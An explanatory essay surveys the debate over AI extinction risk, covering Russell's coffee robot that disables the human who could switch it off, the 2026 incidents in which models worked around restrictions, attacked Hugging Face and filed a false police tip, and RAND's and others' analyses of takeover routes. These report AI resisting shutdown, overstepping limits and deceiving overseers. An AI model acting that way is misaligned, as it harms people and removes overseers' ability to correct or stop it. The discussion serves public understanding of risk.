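The main reply to Zador and LeCun rests on instrumental convergence rather than instincts. Omohundro illustrated this thesis with a chess program that resists being switched off. When LeCun shared the article on Facebook, Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, replied with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the exchange.

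Suppose a robot gets 1 point for fetching coffee, and a human will switch it off with probability p before it gets back. The robot can first press a button that disables the human.

leave the human alone: expected reward = 1 − p

press the button: expected reward = 1

Stuart Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human has some probability p of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot presses the button however small p is, even though it feels no hatred and has no wish to survive for its own sake. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation".

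LeCun replied that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine such an objective without safeguards. If the designer subtracts a penalty h for harming anyone, pressing the button is worth 1 − h, and the robot leaves the human alone whenever h is greater than p. With a 1% chance of being switched off, a penalty of 0.02 would be enough, and a sensible designer would make it enormous. LeCun compared leaving out the penalty to building cars without brakes. He added that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee.

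But a penalty covers only what the designer thought of. A robot that loses points for hurting people could still earn the full point by locking the door or hiding until the coffee was ready. Zador unintentionally gave another example when he argued that an all-powerful robot wouldn't need to kill anyone, because it could put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

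Zador had a better argument about robots that aren't all-powerful. Attacking people is risky for these robots because people retaliate, so it will rarely be the best way to get coffee. This seems right for weak machines, but the threat of retaliation protects people less as machines get stronger.

LeCun's other defence was that people can correct a bad objective once they notice its effects. Facebook, where he then worked, had stopped maximising clicks years earlier. Russell thought this proved his own point, because the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found it unremarkable, since somebody had noticed the problem and fixed it. But Facebook's software could not foresee a change to its objective, and a system that could would have a reason to prevent it, by the same logic as the coffee robot.

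Russell would rather build machines that are unsure what people want. Suppose a robot estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth 2 points to people and a 40% chance of being worth -2 points.

act without giving people a chance to object: 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4

let people stop it if the action is bad: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2

A robot that is uncertain about what people want, but trusts their judgement, does better by letting them control its off switch. It loses that incentive if it becomes certain about what they want or stops trusting their judgement.

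Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, moderated the debate and suspected that the two sides differed mainly in how much risk they would accept. He wrote that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. If failure killed everyone alive, a 0.1% chance of failure would amount to about 8 million expected deaths.

Some philosophers, including Thorstad and Gallow, doubt that the thesis supports so much. Another objection is to the claim that rational agents protect their goals. Dropping a goal isn't irrational, because an agent that no longer has the goal hasn't failed to take the means to any goal it has. But an agent that still has the goal, and judges its options by how well they serve it, would have a reason to prevent the change in advance.

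Russell's robot example shows that a machine can resist control without any instinct for dominance, but real systems may not resist, because they may not pursue a single objective as relentlessly as his robot does.

### Building guardrails into the machine

LeCun now proposes a specific way to keep AI safe, which he calls objective-driven AI. It uses the world models that his company is developing. In Seoul in October 2026, he asked how anyone can make sure a system will act safely if it can't predict the consequences of its own actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). His system would test each plan in its world model and reject any plan predicted to break a guardrail.

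A language model has only learned a tendency to refuse harmful requests, so it may comply with an unusual one. LeCun's system would have the advantage of checking every plan at the moment of acting. He said in TIME's *Yann LeCun* that designing the guardrails is easier than people think because it resembles designing laws.

Laws aren't an encouraging model for the guardrails, since clever people and companies regularly find ways around them. The guardrails would also judge only a plan's predicted result, so a harmful plan would pass if the system wrongly predicted that it was harmless. Somebody also has to define harm in terms the machine can measure. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* points out that LeCun's paper on the design doesn't specify what the guardrails are or how the system learns to apply them.

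In the 2019 debate, LeCun suggested that a second AI could set the objectives for the first. Bengio objected that trained judges of this kind tend to be biased, and that optimising against a fixed one doesn't work. A powerful planner that searched for plans that pass its guardrails might find the guardrails' blind spots, as the attacking programs found KataGo's.

LeCun also predicted that a machine designed solely to neutralise a rogue AI would "win every time" if it had similar computing power, reasoning that specialised machines beat general ones. The specialised programs that beat the Go program KataGo partly support his claim, but they could practise against an unchanging copy of KataGo, and a machine built to stop a rogue AI might not have that advantage.

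### Safe like aircraft

Many AI researchers expect ordinary engineering to make AI safe, without any special theory. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, wrote in June 2023 that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. Hinton and Bengio had just signed a statement comparing that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. In *Existential Risk?* (2023), Ng acknowledged other dangers, including bias, job losses and concentrated power. He cited the computer scientist Chris Manning, who says a quiet majority of the field builds useful software and thinks the risks can be managed.

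Ng also found some merit in the idea that every new technology sets off a moral panic. People once feared that elevators would cause brain fever and that recorded sound would harm babies. These examples are a better reason to discount alarm in newspapers than alarm among the people who built the technology. Ng admitted that fear of AI was unusual in having the support of prominent scientists, and he promised to talk to some of them. His failure to see a route to extinction is weak evidence that none exists, though it is fair to ask worried people to describe one.

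LeCun thinks AI is at the stage turbojets were at in 1930. Nobody could have explained then how to make a turbojet safe, he told Fortune (2023), because nobody had invented one, yet turbojets became extremely reliable. iNews24 reported that by October 2026 he was saying developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building a jet.

However, aviation became safe partly through accidents. LeCun told TIME that making it safe took decades of careful engineering, and the magazine's editors added a note that thousands of passengers died along the way. After each crash, investigators could study the wreckage and manufacturers could change the design. Nobody could do that after an AI accident that killed everyone or permanently took control away from people.

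Suppose developers build 100 powerful systems, each with an independent 1% chance of failing catastrophically. If people can recover from a failure, they should expect about one and can learn from it. If the first failure is final, the chance of getting through all 100 systems without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To raise that chance to 99%, developers would have to cut the risk per system a hundredfold, to 0.01%, without being able to learn from an earlier catastrophic failure.

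LeCun would reply that AI will advance gradually, so weaker systems will fail first in ways people survive. Developers have already learned a lot from small failures, which supports this reply, but it depends on the small failures resembling the large ones. Unlike an aircraft, which performs the same whether or not it is being inspected, an AI that is too weak to resist correction might behave well only until it is strong enough to resist. Its early good behaviour would then be weak evidence of what it would do later.

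LeCun said in 2023 that if a system looks dangerous, "you just don't build it", and that in any case it would run in a data centre with an off switch. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues discuss this idea that people will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). They think any chances that come after a superintelligence exists are nearly useless, because it could copy itself, hack its way to resources or make itself too important to switch off. But they assume these abilities largely by definition, and some sceptics doubt that intelligence brings so much power. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, once asked whether people wouldn't simply notice and turn the computers off. He later described AI as an existential risk, mainly because of malicious use.

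Swoboda and colleagues find the earlier chance more promising, but people would have to recognise the danger and agree to stop. A 2023 open letter asked for a six-month pause, but no leading laboratory joined. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days. That shows a laboratory can stop, but it was one company's brief pause after something had already gone wrong.

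### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the most detailed case that people will stay in control. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) groups AI with electricity and the internet as a "normal" technology, meaning one that can transform society but does so through familiar processes. They don't use superintelligence as a premise, because they consider the usual concept of it incoherent.

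The argument starts with how slowly new technology spreads. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, describe four stages: researchers invent a method, such as the language model; developers build products on it, such as a code editor; individuals try the products; and people and organisations adapt to what the products can do. A breakthrough in the method speeds up only the first stage. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and working practices. Hospitals and banks have further reasons to move slowly, since their mistakes have serious consequences and regulators are watching.

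Slow adoption gives people time to apply controls. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a capable AI doesn't automatically gain power, because organisations decide what it may do. An AI that took instructions far too literally would fail at errands long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They also draw on methods from computer security and industrial safety, in which operators give a program only the access it needs, monitor what it does and install automatic cut-offs. These controls could work even if the AI had bad values, which makes this argument stronger than LeCun's hope that designers will specify the right objectives.

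"AI as Normal Technology," by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, recommends resilience, which means preparing society to absorb failures and recover from them. For example, they would fight fraudulent email mainly with better filters, because a model asked to write a persuasive message has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a criminal. They oppose drastic measures aimed at superintelligence because they think such measures would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. They also think it is too early to plan for AGI in detail. Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, quotes their comparison with the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could hardly have predicted the details.

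*AI is Not Normal Technology* accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of inferring that AI is like earlier technologies because its effects will arrive gradually. Effects that are gradual at first may not stay gradual, and AI can make plans, unlike electricity. The paper still says they are probably closer to right than wrong about how much the labour market will have changed by 2035. So a person can accept their account of how AI will be adopted without accepting their account of its risks.

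A more serious problem is that slow adoption does little to contain an AI that is still inside the company developing it. For example, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during testing, which would have happened however cautious hospitals and banks were about adopting AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted in 2025 that AI would not clearly outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Neither prediction has clearly failed, but the 2026 results on forecasting and persuasion make both seem less likely to hold. The persuasion result doesn't directly refute the prediction about persuasion, because it concerned donations, which aren't necessarily against the donor's interests.

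*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* appeared in September 2025, partly because people had adopted the "normal technology" thesis after finding OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing. The guide says they misunderstood the thesis, which doesn't depend on whether one model is impressive. By the same reasoning, the mathematical proofs of 2026 don't refute it. The thesis would be harder to defend if AI started gaining real power faster than organisations could put controls in place.

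### The incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 tested these arguments on real systems. On 9 October, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. According to the company's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), in most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

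OpenAI's pause, from 20 September to 1 October, followed the discovery that a research model had gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

None of this looks like a drive for dominance, so Zador and LeCun's original claim still holds. The behaviour fits Russell's argument better, since the models treated a restriction as an obstacle to their task. It was still very far from resisting human control, and it doesn't show that the models wanted to protect themselves. But LeCun also said in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous and that systems had "no way to spontaneously deviate" from their original behaviour, and that remark is now out of date.

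LeCun blames the people in charge for the Hugging Face attack involving OpenAI's agents. He told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and that the test environments meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". He considers such incidents totally preventable. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, agrees. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026), he called the attack the result of bad engineering practices and said that OpenAI had encouraged the behaviour. He said chemical engineers would never have allowed explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong.

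Bengio concluded from the same summer's events that humanity is losing control of AI. *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that he wants guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls and considers autonomous agents the central threat.

Sceptics and worriers mostly agree about what happened but differ over what it implies for the future. LeCun and Jordan attribute it to a mistake that better engineers could avoid. Bengio is more concerned with what the same mistake would do in a more capable system. The disagreement also reflects whether people see AI mainly as a tool or as an agent, a division that surveys of AI researchers have also found. People who see AI as a tool blame a careless owner when it causes harm, while those who see it as an agent treat its getting round a restriction as evidence about the agent itself.

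Both readings of the incident can be true, but the sceptical one creates a problem for sceptics. LeCun argued in 2019 that nobody clever enough to build very powerful AI would be stupid enough to leave out the safeguards. He now says that one of the leading laboratories did a terrible job of containing its models. If the engineering was as bad as he says, it is less reassuring to hear that engineers will take care of the problem. Swoboda and colleagues make a related point about the argument that AI is dangerous only because of human weakness. If every failure counts as human error, the claim is always true, but it gives no reason to expect people to stop making errors.

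Optimists can fairly point out that both companies then noticed the problem, tightened their controls and published an account of it, much as an aircraft manufacturer might after a crash.

The controls had mixed success. In one of Anthropic's cases, a model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. An ordinary spam filter caught the tip, as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope. But detecting and reporting the incident took two months, which the police called "unacceptable", according to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026). Likewise, OpenAI's ability to stop a model in 35 seconds helps only if someone realises in time that the model needs to be stopped.

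### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Another objection is that worrying about extinction diverts attention from the harm AI already does. Zador and LeCun raised this objection in 2019, when they were more concerned about weapons, unemployment and inequality. Ng quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who calls warnings of doom a huge distraction from discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Some critics add that AI companies benefit, because talk of future superintelligence draws regulators' attention away from today's products.

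Swoboda and colleagues break this argument into four claims about the effects of talking about existential risk. Such talk supposedly increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to neglect current problems. For each claim, they ask whether the effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

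ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the worry about AI and the growth in generative AI investment, which rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion in 2023. In 2024, California's governor signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from large models, which is roughly the opposite of what one would expect if concern about catastrophe were distracting from present harms. Organisations that work on those harms had also continued to receive funding. Swoboda and colleagues allow that some trade-offs are real, since the best safeguard against biased data may do nothing against a rogue system, but overall they find little evidence of distraction. They aren't neutral observers, because one of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause, but readers can check their examples.

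In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi used three survey experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, to test whether warnings of catastrophe draw public concern away from immediate harms. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms, or its benefits, then rated how much various risks worried them. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. Overall, participants worried considerably more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

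This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, in which one fear pushes out another. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a person can worry about two things at once, but parliaments have limited time and newspapers have limited front-page space. Reading a few headlines is also much less exposure than the public got in September 2026, when the threat of extinction dominated the news for weeks. Jordan complained that the subject becomes very harmful once it takes over public debate. A study that tracked legislators' time or regulators' budgets through a period like that would test his complaint better.

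Even proof that concern about extinction distracts people from present harms would not show how likely extinction is. If the risk is close to zero, most of the attention it gets is wasted, whether or not other causes lose attention as a result. But a 10% risk would deserve a great deal of attention, and concern about present harms could equally be distracting people from it.

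## Specialists' studies of how extinction could happen

Most of the debate about AI and extinction is about how capable AI could become, what goals it would have, and whether people could control it. A few researchers instead ask what it would take to kill every human. They choose a possible cause, such as nuclear war, list everything that would have to happen for it to leave no survivors, and work out which of those things an AI could bring about.

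*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets out the steps that extinction would require. A harmful process must start, spread, continue despite attempts to stop it and then defeat the survivors' efforts to carry on. Each step needs its own evidence, so evidence that AI could cause a terrible disaster isn't enough to show that it could cause extinction. Specialists can check the steps in their own field, such as those involving fallout or epidemics, without taking a view on machine intelligence.

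### The RAND study

The best-known study of this kind is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by RAND, a US research organisation that became known for its Cold War work on preventing nuclear catastrophe. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* and says that pandemics and nuclear war seem more real to him than AI doom. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. His co-authors, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, had both contributed to a broader RAND assessment of catastrophic risks (2024), Lathrop on AI and Moon on nuclear war. Vermeer mentions no virologists or climate scientists, so the study is better described as the work of experienced risk analysts than of specialists in those fields.

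The team tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was "conclusively an extinction threat". They thought people were too numerous, adaptable and spread out for an AI to kill them all. They defined extinction as the death of every human and asked whether an AI could cause it, leaving aside whether it would try.

For nuclear war, the RAND team found "no plausible way" for an AI to cause extinction. Nine countries have a little over 12,000 warheads between them. Even if an AI launched them all, it could not hit everyone directly, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. But this is reassuring only about the last step, from nuclear war to extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on these dangers, points out in *Yes RAND, AI could really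 cause human extinction* (2025) that the RAND team took seriously the possibility that an AI could deceive the people with authority to launch or gain control of the weapons itself. A war that killed billions would still count as survivable by the team's test.

Pandemics worried them more. The basic arithmetic is simple:

survivors = population × (1 − share killed)

A disease that killed 99.99% of the world's 8 billion people would leave 800,000 alive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000, a disease would have to kill about 99.99995% of humanity. The survivors' prospects would also depend on where they were, since 4,000 people in one valley would have a better chance than 4,000 scattered across the world in pairs.

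The team nevertheless judged that engineered pathogens could probably come close to 100% lethality. The main obstacle to extinction was that some communities would isolate themselves once they heard what was happening, and an AI would have to reach them too. Vermeer and his colleagues could not determine whether this was a likely route to extinction, but wrote that they "cannot rule out the possibility" (quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025).

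Geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate, came closest to refuting the team's hypothesis. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because people could move as far as the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer says that a mass of these gases smaller than the world's yearly production of plastic would leave nowhere habitable. The team called this "a true extinction threat", but found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in it.

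An AI would need four things to succeed by any of these routes:

1. the objective of causing extinction
2. control over the physical systems that do the damage
3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing
4. the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it had died

Vermeer writes that an AI lacking even one of these would fail. He also thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

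Current systems are still a long way from having all four. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), they would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Deception has probably advanced furthest, as the invented GitHub user suggests. Survival without human maintainers looks the most distant, because it would require machines that could run power stations and replace worn-out chips. An AI that understood this would have a reason to wait until such machines existed, so the requirement gives people time but not permanent protection.

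The claim that an AI would need to have extinction as its objective is more doubtful. Vermeer says that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. For geoengineering, the team's reason is that an AI would have to hide such a huge operation from people, but it would need to hide the operation only while people could stop it. If people had already lost control, an AI could ruin the atmosphere as a by-product of its own industry, without intending to kill anyone.

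Vermeer concludes that it is "not absurd" to think AI could kill everyone, but he opposes shutting down its development because people care a great deal about the benefits. He recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, watching more closely for pandemics and funding AI safety research. These measures make sense whatever the risk from AI is. His case against a shutdown depends on how he weighs an uncertain catastrophe against expected benefits, a judgment that expertise in how weapons kill can't decide.

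### Checkpoints on the way to extinction

Two years before the RAND study, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that people would get plenty of warning. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible, then consider how one species wipes out another, which is by competing for the same resources, hunting it or changing the environment so much that it can't survive. They think none of these applies to AI as it stands.

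Richards and colleagues argue mainly that AI depends on people for electricity, chips, cables and data centres, so killing us would be suicidal. They expect a superintelligence to preserve humanity because it would need us, much as people need the plants that make oxygen. Before it could do without us, somebody would have to automate mining, chip-making, the building of power stations, and all the shipping and other logistics. Robotics is advancing much more slowly than software, and each major step towards full automation would be a chance for people to reconsider. Deciding whether to give AI autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction would be another, and Richards and colleagues think people should oppose that whether or not the AI is superintelligent.

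They also reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally eliminate less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and may have helped kill three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. The example shows that intelligence isn't the decisive factor in extinctions and that a species can cause one without having any objective, which makes the first item on RAND's list look less necessary.

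Mutual dependence isn't very comforting either, as a Dartmouth College undergraduate pointed out in *A response to the Richards et al.'s "The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk"*. It would end once machines could maintain themselves, and until then people might survive only as a resource for an AI that had already taken control of the future. Dependence also doesn't guarantee protection, since people clear forests even though they depend on plants for oxygen. The student added that countries have military and economic reasons to hand infrastructure over to AI, so they might pass some checkpoints on purpose.

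A checkpoint also helps only if people recognise it. Swoboda and colleagues note that new models have shown abilities their developers didn't predict, and that tools for explaining how a model works can give plausible but misleading explanations. A sudden improvement in planning or deception would be harder to see than automated mines and ports. Moon, from the RAND team, has since worked on better warning signs. In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) derive three indicators of risk from models that ecologists use for populations and ecosystems. If such indicators worked, people could agree in advance on the level at which to stop.

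Richards and colleagues compare worry about extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. By that logic, any chance of an infinite loss, however small, outweighs every ordinary concern, and they rightly find this an unconvincing way to set priorities. But the comparison works only if the chance is tiny. Vermeer says forecasters often put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at between 0% and 10%. A 10% risk would justify concern without any appeal to infinite loss, although near 0% the wager is the only argument left for concern.

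### titotal's bullseye

titotal, the blogger who beat Stockfish when it played without its queen, made a related argument in 2023 about whether an AI could conquer the world. He is a computational physicist and asks readers not to treat him as an expert on machine learning. He pictures two targets. Developers are trying to hit one of them, an AI that doesn't want to kill or enslave everyone. The other is an AI that could do so if it tried. Every system falls into one of four groups, depending on which targets it hits:

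| | Could not conquer the world | Could conquer the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Doesn't want to** | flawed tool | friendly superman |
| **Wants to** | warning shot | human extinction |

Humanity survives if developers learn to make AI safe before anyone builds one capable of conquest. People worried about AI often argue that most possible minds would be hostile. titotal replies that most possible minds, including all 8 billion human ones, are also incapable of conquering the world, and that developers don't pick minds at random.

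He expects early AI systems to fail at conquest because all complex software has bugs and all known minds have flaws. Training removes the flaws that hurt performance on the training tasks but leaves many of the others. The chess champion Bobby Fischer, for example, believed wild conspiracy theories, but never lost a game because of them. Conquering the world would also involve steps that no computer can calculate exactly, because of the limits on prediction, so an AI would need experiments that might fail or reveal its plans. A hostile AI that waited to grow stronger might also be overtaken by a newer rival, so some would rebel too early and alert everyone.

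In one of his stories, each new AI has a one in a million chance of being friendly and a one in a billion chance of being able to conquer the world. Nearly every AI would be hostile but too weak to take over. People would see hundreds or thousands of failed rebellions long before a successful one, and would respond with bans, monitoring and safety research. The numbers are only illustrative, but humanity could survive even if friendly AI were very unlikely, provided that conquering the world was hard enough.

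The argument depends heavily on whether conquest lies outside what developers train AI to do. A reader objected that companies will deliberately train AI in strategic planning, cybersecurity, engineering, running large organisations and getting people to do things. Running a multinational company has much more in common with taking over the world than chess has with judging conspiracy theories. The queen-odds games support this objection, because chess engines got much better at them after training for them. KataGo is a better example for titotal, since training never fully removed its weakness.

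Another reader pointed out that if one AI can't destroy the world, people will build a stronger one. titotal answered that each failure would make the next attempt harder, because people would be more alert. His story assumes that better monitoring cancels out better AI, so the chance of conquest stays at one in a billion from one generation to the next. That is possible, but so far the response to trouble has been modest, as with OpenAI's eleven-day pause. An attempted rebellion, though, would surely provoke a much stronger reaction.

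titotal also suggests that friendly AI could protect people from hostile AI. Yann LeCun expects something similar with persuasion, in the chain of reasoning that Koçak and colleagues extracted from his podcast interview. Everyone would have an AI assistant at least as clever as the attacker's, and it would block manipulative messages as a spam filter does. If this worked, it would make it much harder for an AI to recruit the human helpers that the RAND team thought it would need.

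### Danger from the people who use AI

Nielsen thinks sceptics are wrong to concentrate on rogue machines. He asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap, easily made technology that could end humanity or kill most of it. Bostrom named the idea that such recipes exist the Vulnerable World Hypothesis. Nobody knows of such a recipe yet. Nielsen worries that superintelligence could find one in a few years, when people might have taken centuries or never found it, and could let far less skilled people use it. The danger would remain even if the AI were obedient, because it could serve someone who wanted a catastrophe.

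This means the AI doesn't have to meet every requirement on RAND's list itself. A person can supply the objective, do the physical work and keep the plan secret, and it doesn't matter if the AI stops running afterwards. They would still face the difficulty of killing everyone, which RAND found severe for any attacker, human or machine.

Some people want the world to end. Nielsen cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, including some with scientific training. Its leaders tried to bring about an apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons and killed dozens of people. Nielsen fears that AI could supply the competence such groups usually lack. But the case also supports the sceptics, because the cult had money, trained staff and several years to work, and still fell far short of its aim. Kasparov's point that AI can't provide the equipment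 also applies.

The number of people with access matters as much as how dangerous each one is. If N groups each have an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, then

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose each group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is about 0.1% a year with ten groups and about 63% with 10,000. A technology that is fairly safe in the hands of a few governments could be disastrous once thousands of groups have it, even if nobody becomes more malicious. This assumes that a usable recipe exists and that nobody improves the defences, and sceptics can dispute both.

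Nielsen thinks the best sceptical answer is that people could, with AI's help, control the equipment for making viruses, screen orders for dangerous genetic sequences and rely on the police and intelligence agencies. Societies have usually dealt with new technology this way, by fixing problems as they appear. He expects this approach to work well for a while, then fail if AI makes discoveries faster than institutions can adapt.

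He also concludes, more controversially, that much alignment research is counterproductive, because controllable AI is easier to sell and so arrives sooner. This doesn't follow from his main argument. Preventing misuse would help little against a machine nobody could control, and his own list of defences includes AI that does what defenders ask. He is more convincing when he says that doubts about rogue AI don't rule out the whole risk.

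### Losing control without dying out

The Existential Risk Observatory's main objection to the RAND study is that conquerors seldom kill everybody. In May 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.013% of the country's population of 9 million. The comparison makes conquest look easier than it is, since a German army had already invaded, but the general point is sound. An AI that had gained control could take as long as it liked to do anything else, including causing human extinction.

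Extinction is also only one kind of existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki treat permanent disempowerment separately. In that outcome, people lose their influence over civilisation's future and any realistic way of getting it back, even if they live in comfort. This could happen without an attack, if people handed over one decision after another to AI until they could no longer take them back. The two outcomes can have very different probabilities. In AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, an anonymous alignment researcher at a major AI company put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 25% and the chance that it permanently disempowers humanity at 85%.

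One person's figures are weak evidence, but they show how someone could accept every calculation in the RAND study and still be extremely worried. The size and spread of the population make extinction difficult but offer hardly any protection against a loss of power. Showing that the loss would be permanent is harder. The Netherlands was free again within five years because foreign armies liberated it, whereas people would have no outside help against an AI that controlled the whole world. If the handover were gradual, people might still keep the means to reverse it, and Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegating decisions isn't enough to show that the loss is permanent.

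### Routes nobody has listed

The Observatory also objects that the RAND team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three known methods. Predicting what a much cleverer opponent would do is an unreliable way to show that humans are safe. A commenter replied that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, and that the Observatory should have named a method the team missed.

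Both have a point. A sceptic can't refute a danger that nobody has described, and anyone could raise the same objection to any reassuring study. But people do discover new methods. A similar study in 1930 could not have included nuclear weapons, because nobody had discovered fission. Nielsen gives a more recent example that isn't one of RAND's three routes, mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Some scientists think that immune systems would fail to recognise them and that they could cause a mass extinction. In 2024, researchers who had been working towards mirror life joined others in warning about it and publicly gave up the work.

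Some of the team's reasoning would apply even to an unknown method. Bombs and infections have to reach people one by one, including the last few thousand in remote places, while a change to the whole environment affects people wherever they are. That is why the potent gases worried the RAND team more than bombs did, and it fits Richards and colleagues' observation that extinctions generally come from environmental change. The search for a missing route should probably start with changes of this kind.

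Specialist knowledge is most reliable about obstacles that don't depend on who the attacker is, such as the limited number of nuclear warheads and the area of the world's farmland. Other obstacles are practical, such as a shortage of skilled helpers, equipment or capable robots. Specialists know these best, but they know them from human attempts, and judging whether AI could overcome them requires knowledge of AI. The RAND team thought that spreading a pathogen to everyone would take either human assistance or generally capable robots, and knowledge of disease isn't enough to predict how soon such robots will exist. Biosecurity and nuclear experts who give a single numerical forecast therefore have to combine judgements about their own field with judgements about AI.

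Expertise does not always make people more sceptical. Admiral Leahy was too sceptical about the atomic bomb, but Ted Taylor, the leading American designer of nuclear weapons, thought it very plausible that people could make one far more easily than outsiders imagined. No private group is known to have done so, perhaps because of a practical obstacle, the difficulty of getting nuclear material. ÓhÉigeartaigh observes in *Extinction of the human species* that every proposed cause of human extinction is either historically very improbable or entirely unprecedented. Specialists therefore have no past cases to show them which obstacles would prevent extinction. They are still the most likely to notice a new danger in their own field, as the mirror-life researchers did.

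## Surveys of AI researchers

Virologists and nuclear analysts can say how hard it would be to kill everyone, but not whether AI will become capable enough to try. People usually ask AI researchers that question, and several teams have surveyed large numbers of them.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The most quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that results from a 2024 round were "coming soon". The 2023 round is still the usual point of comparison. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), for example, compares the 2023 results with answers from 241 language models. The models' 10% is twice the researchers' median, but it is hardly independent, since the models were trained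 on what people have written about the subject.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 survey. The team wrote to everyone they could find who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 2,778 people (15%) replied. The invitation offered $50 and described the subject as the future of AI progress, without mentioning risk.

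Nearly all respondents answered two questions that mentioned extinction. For one, they had to assume that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divide 100% among five outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad ("e.g. human extinction"). The other had three versions, assigned at random, all about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

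| What the question asked about | Median answer | Share who said at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 5% | 47% |
| The same, caused by people's inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 51% |
| The same from AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| An extremely bad outcome, assuming machines surpass people at every task | 5% | 38% |

Answers varied widely around the medians. On the first question, the mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures.

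The median was 10% among respondents asked about extinction caused by losing control of AI, twice the median among those asked about extinction from AI by any route. This is odd, because the first outcome is included in the second and so can't be more likely. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

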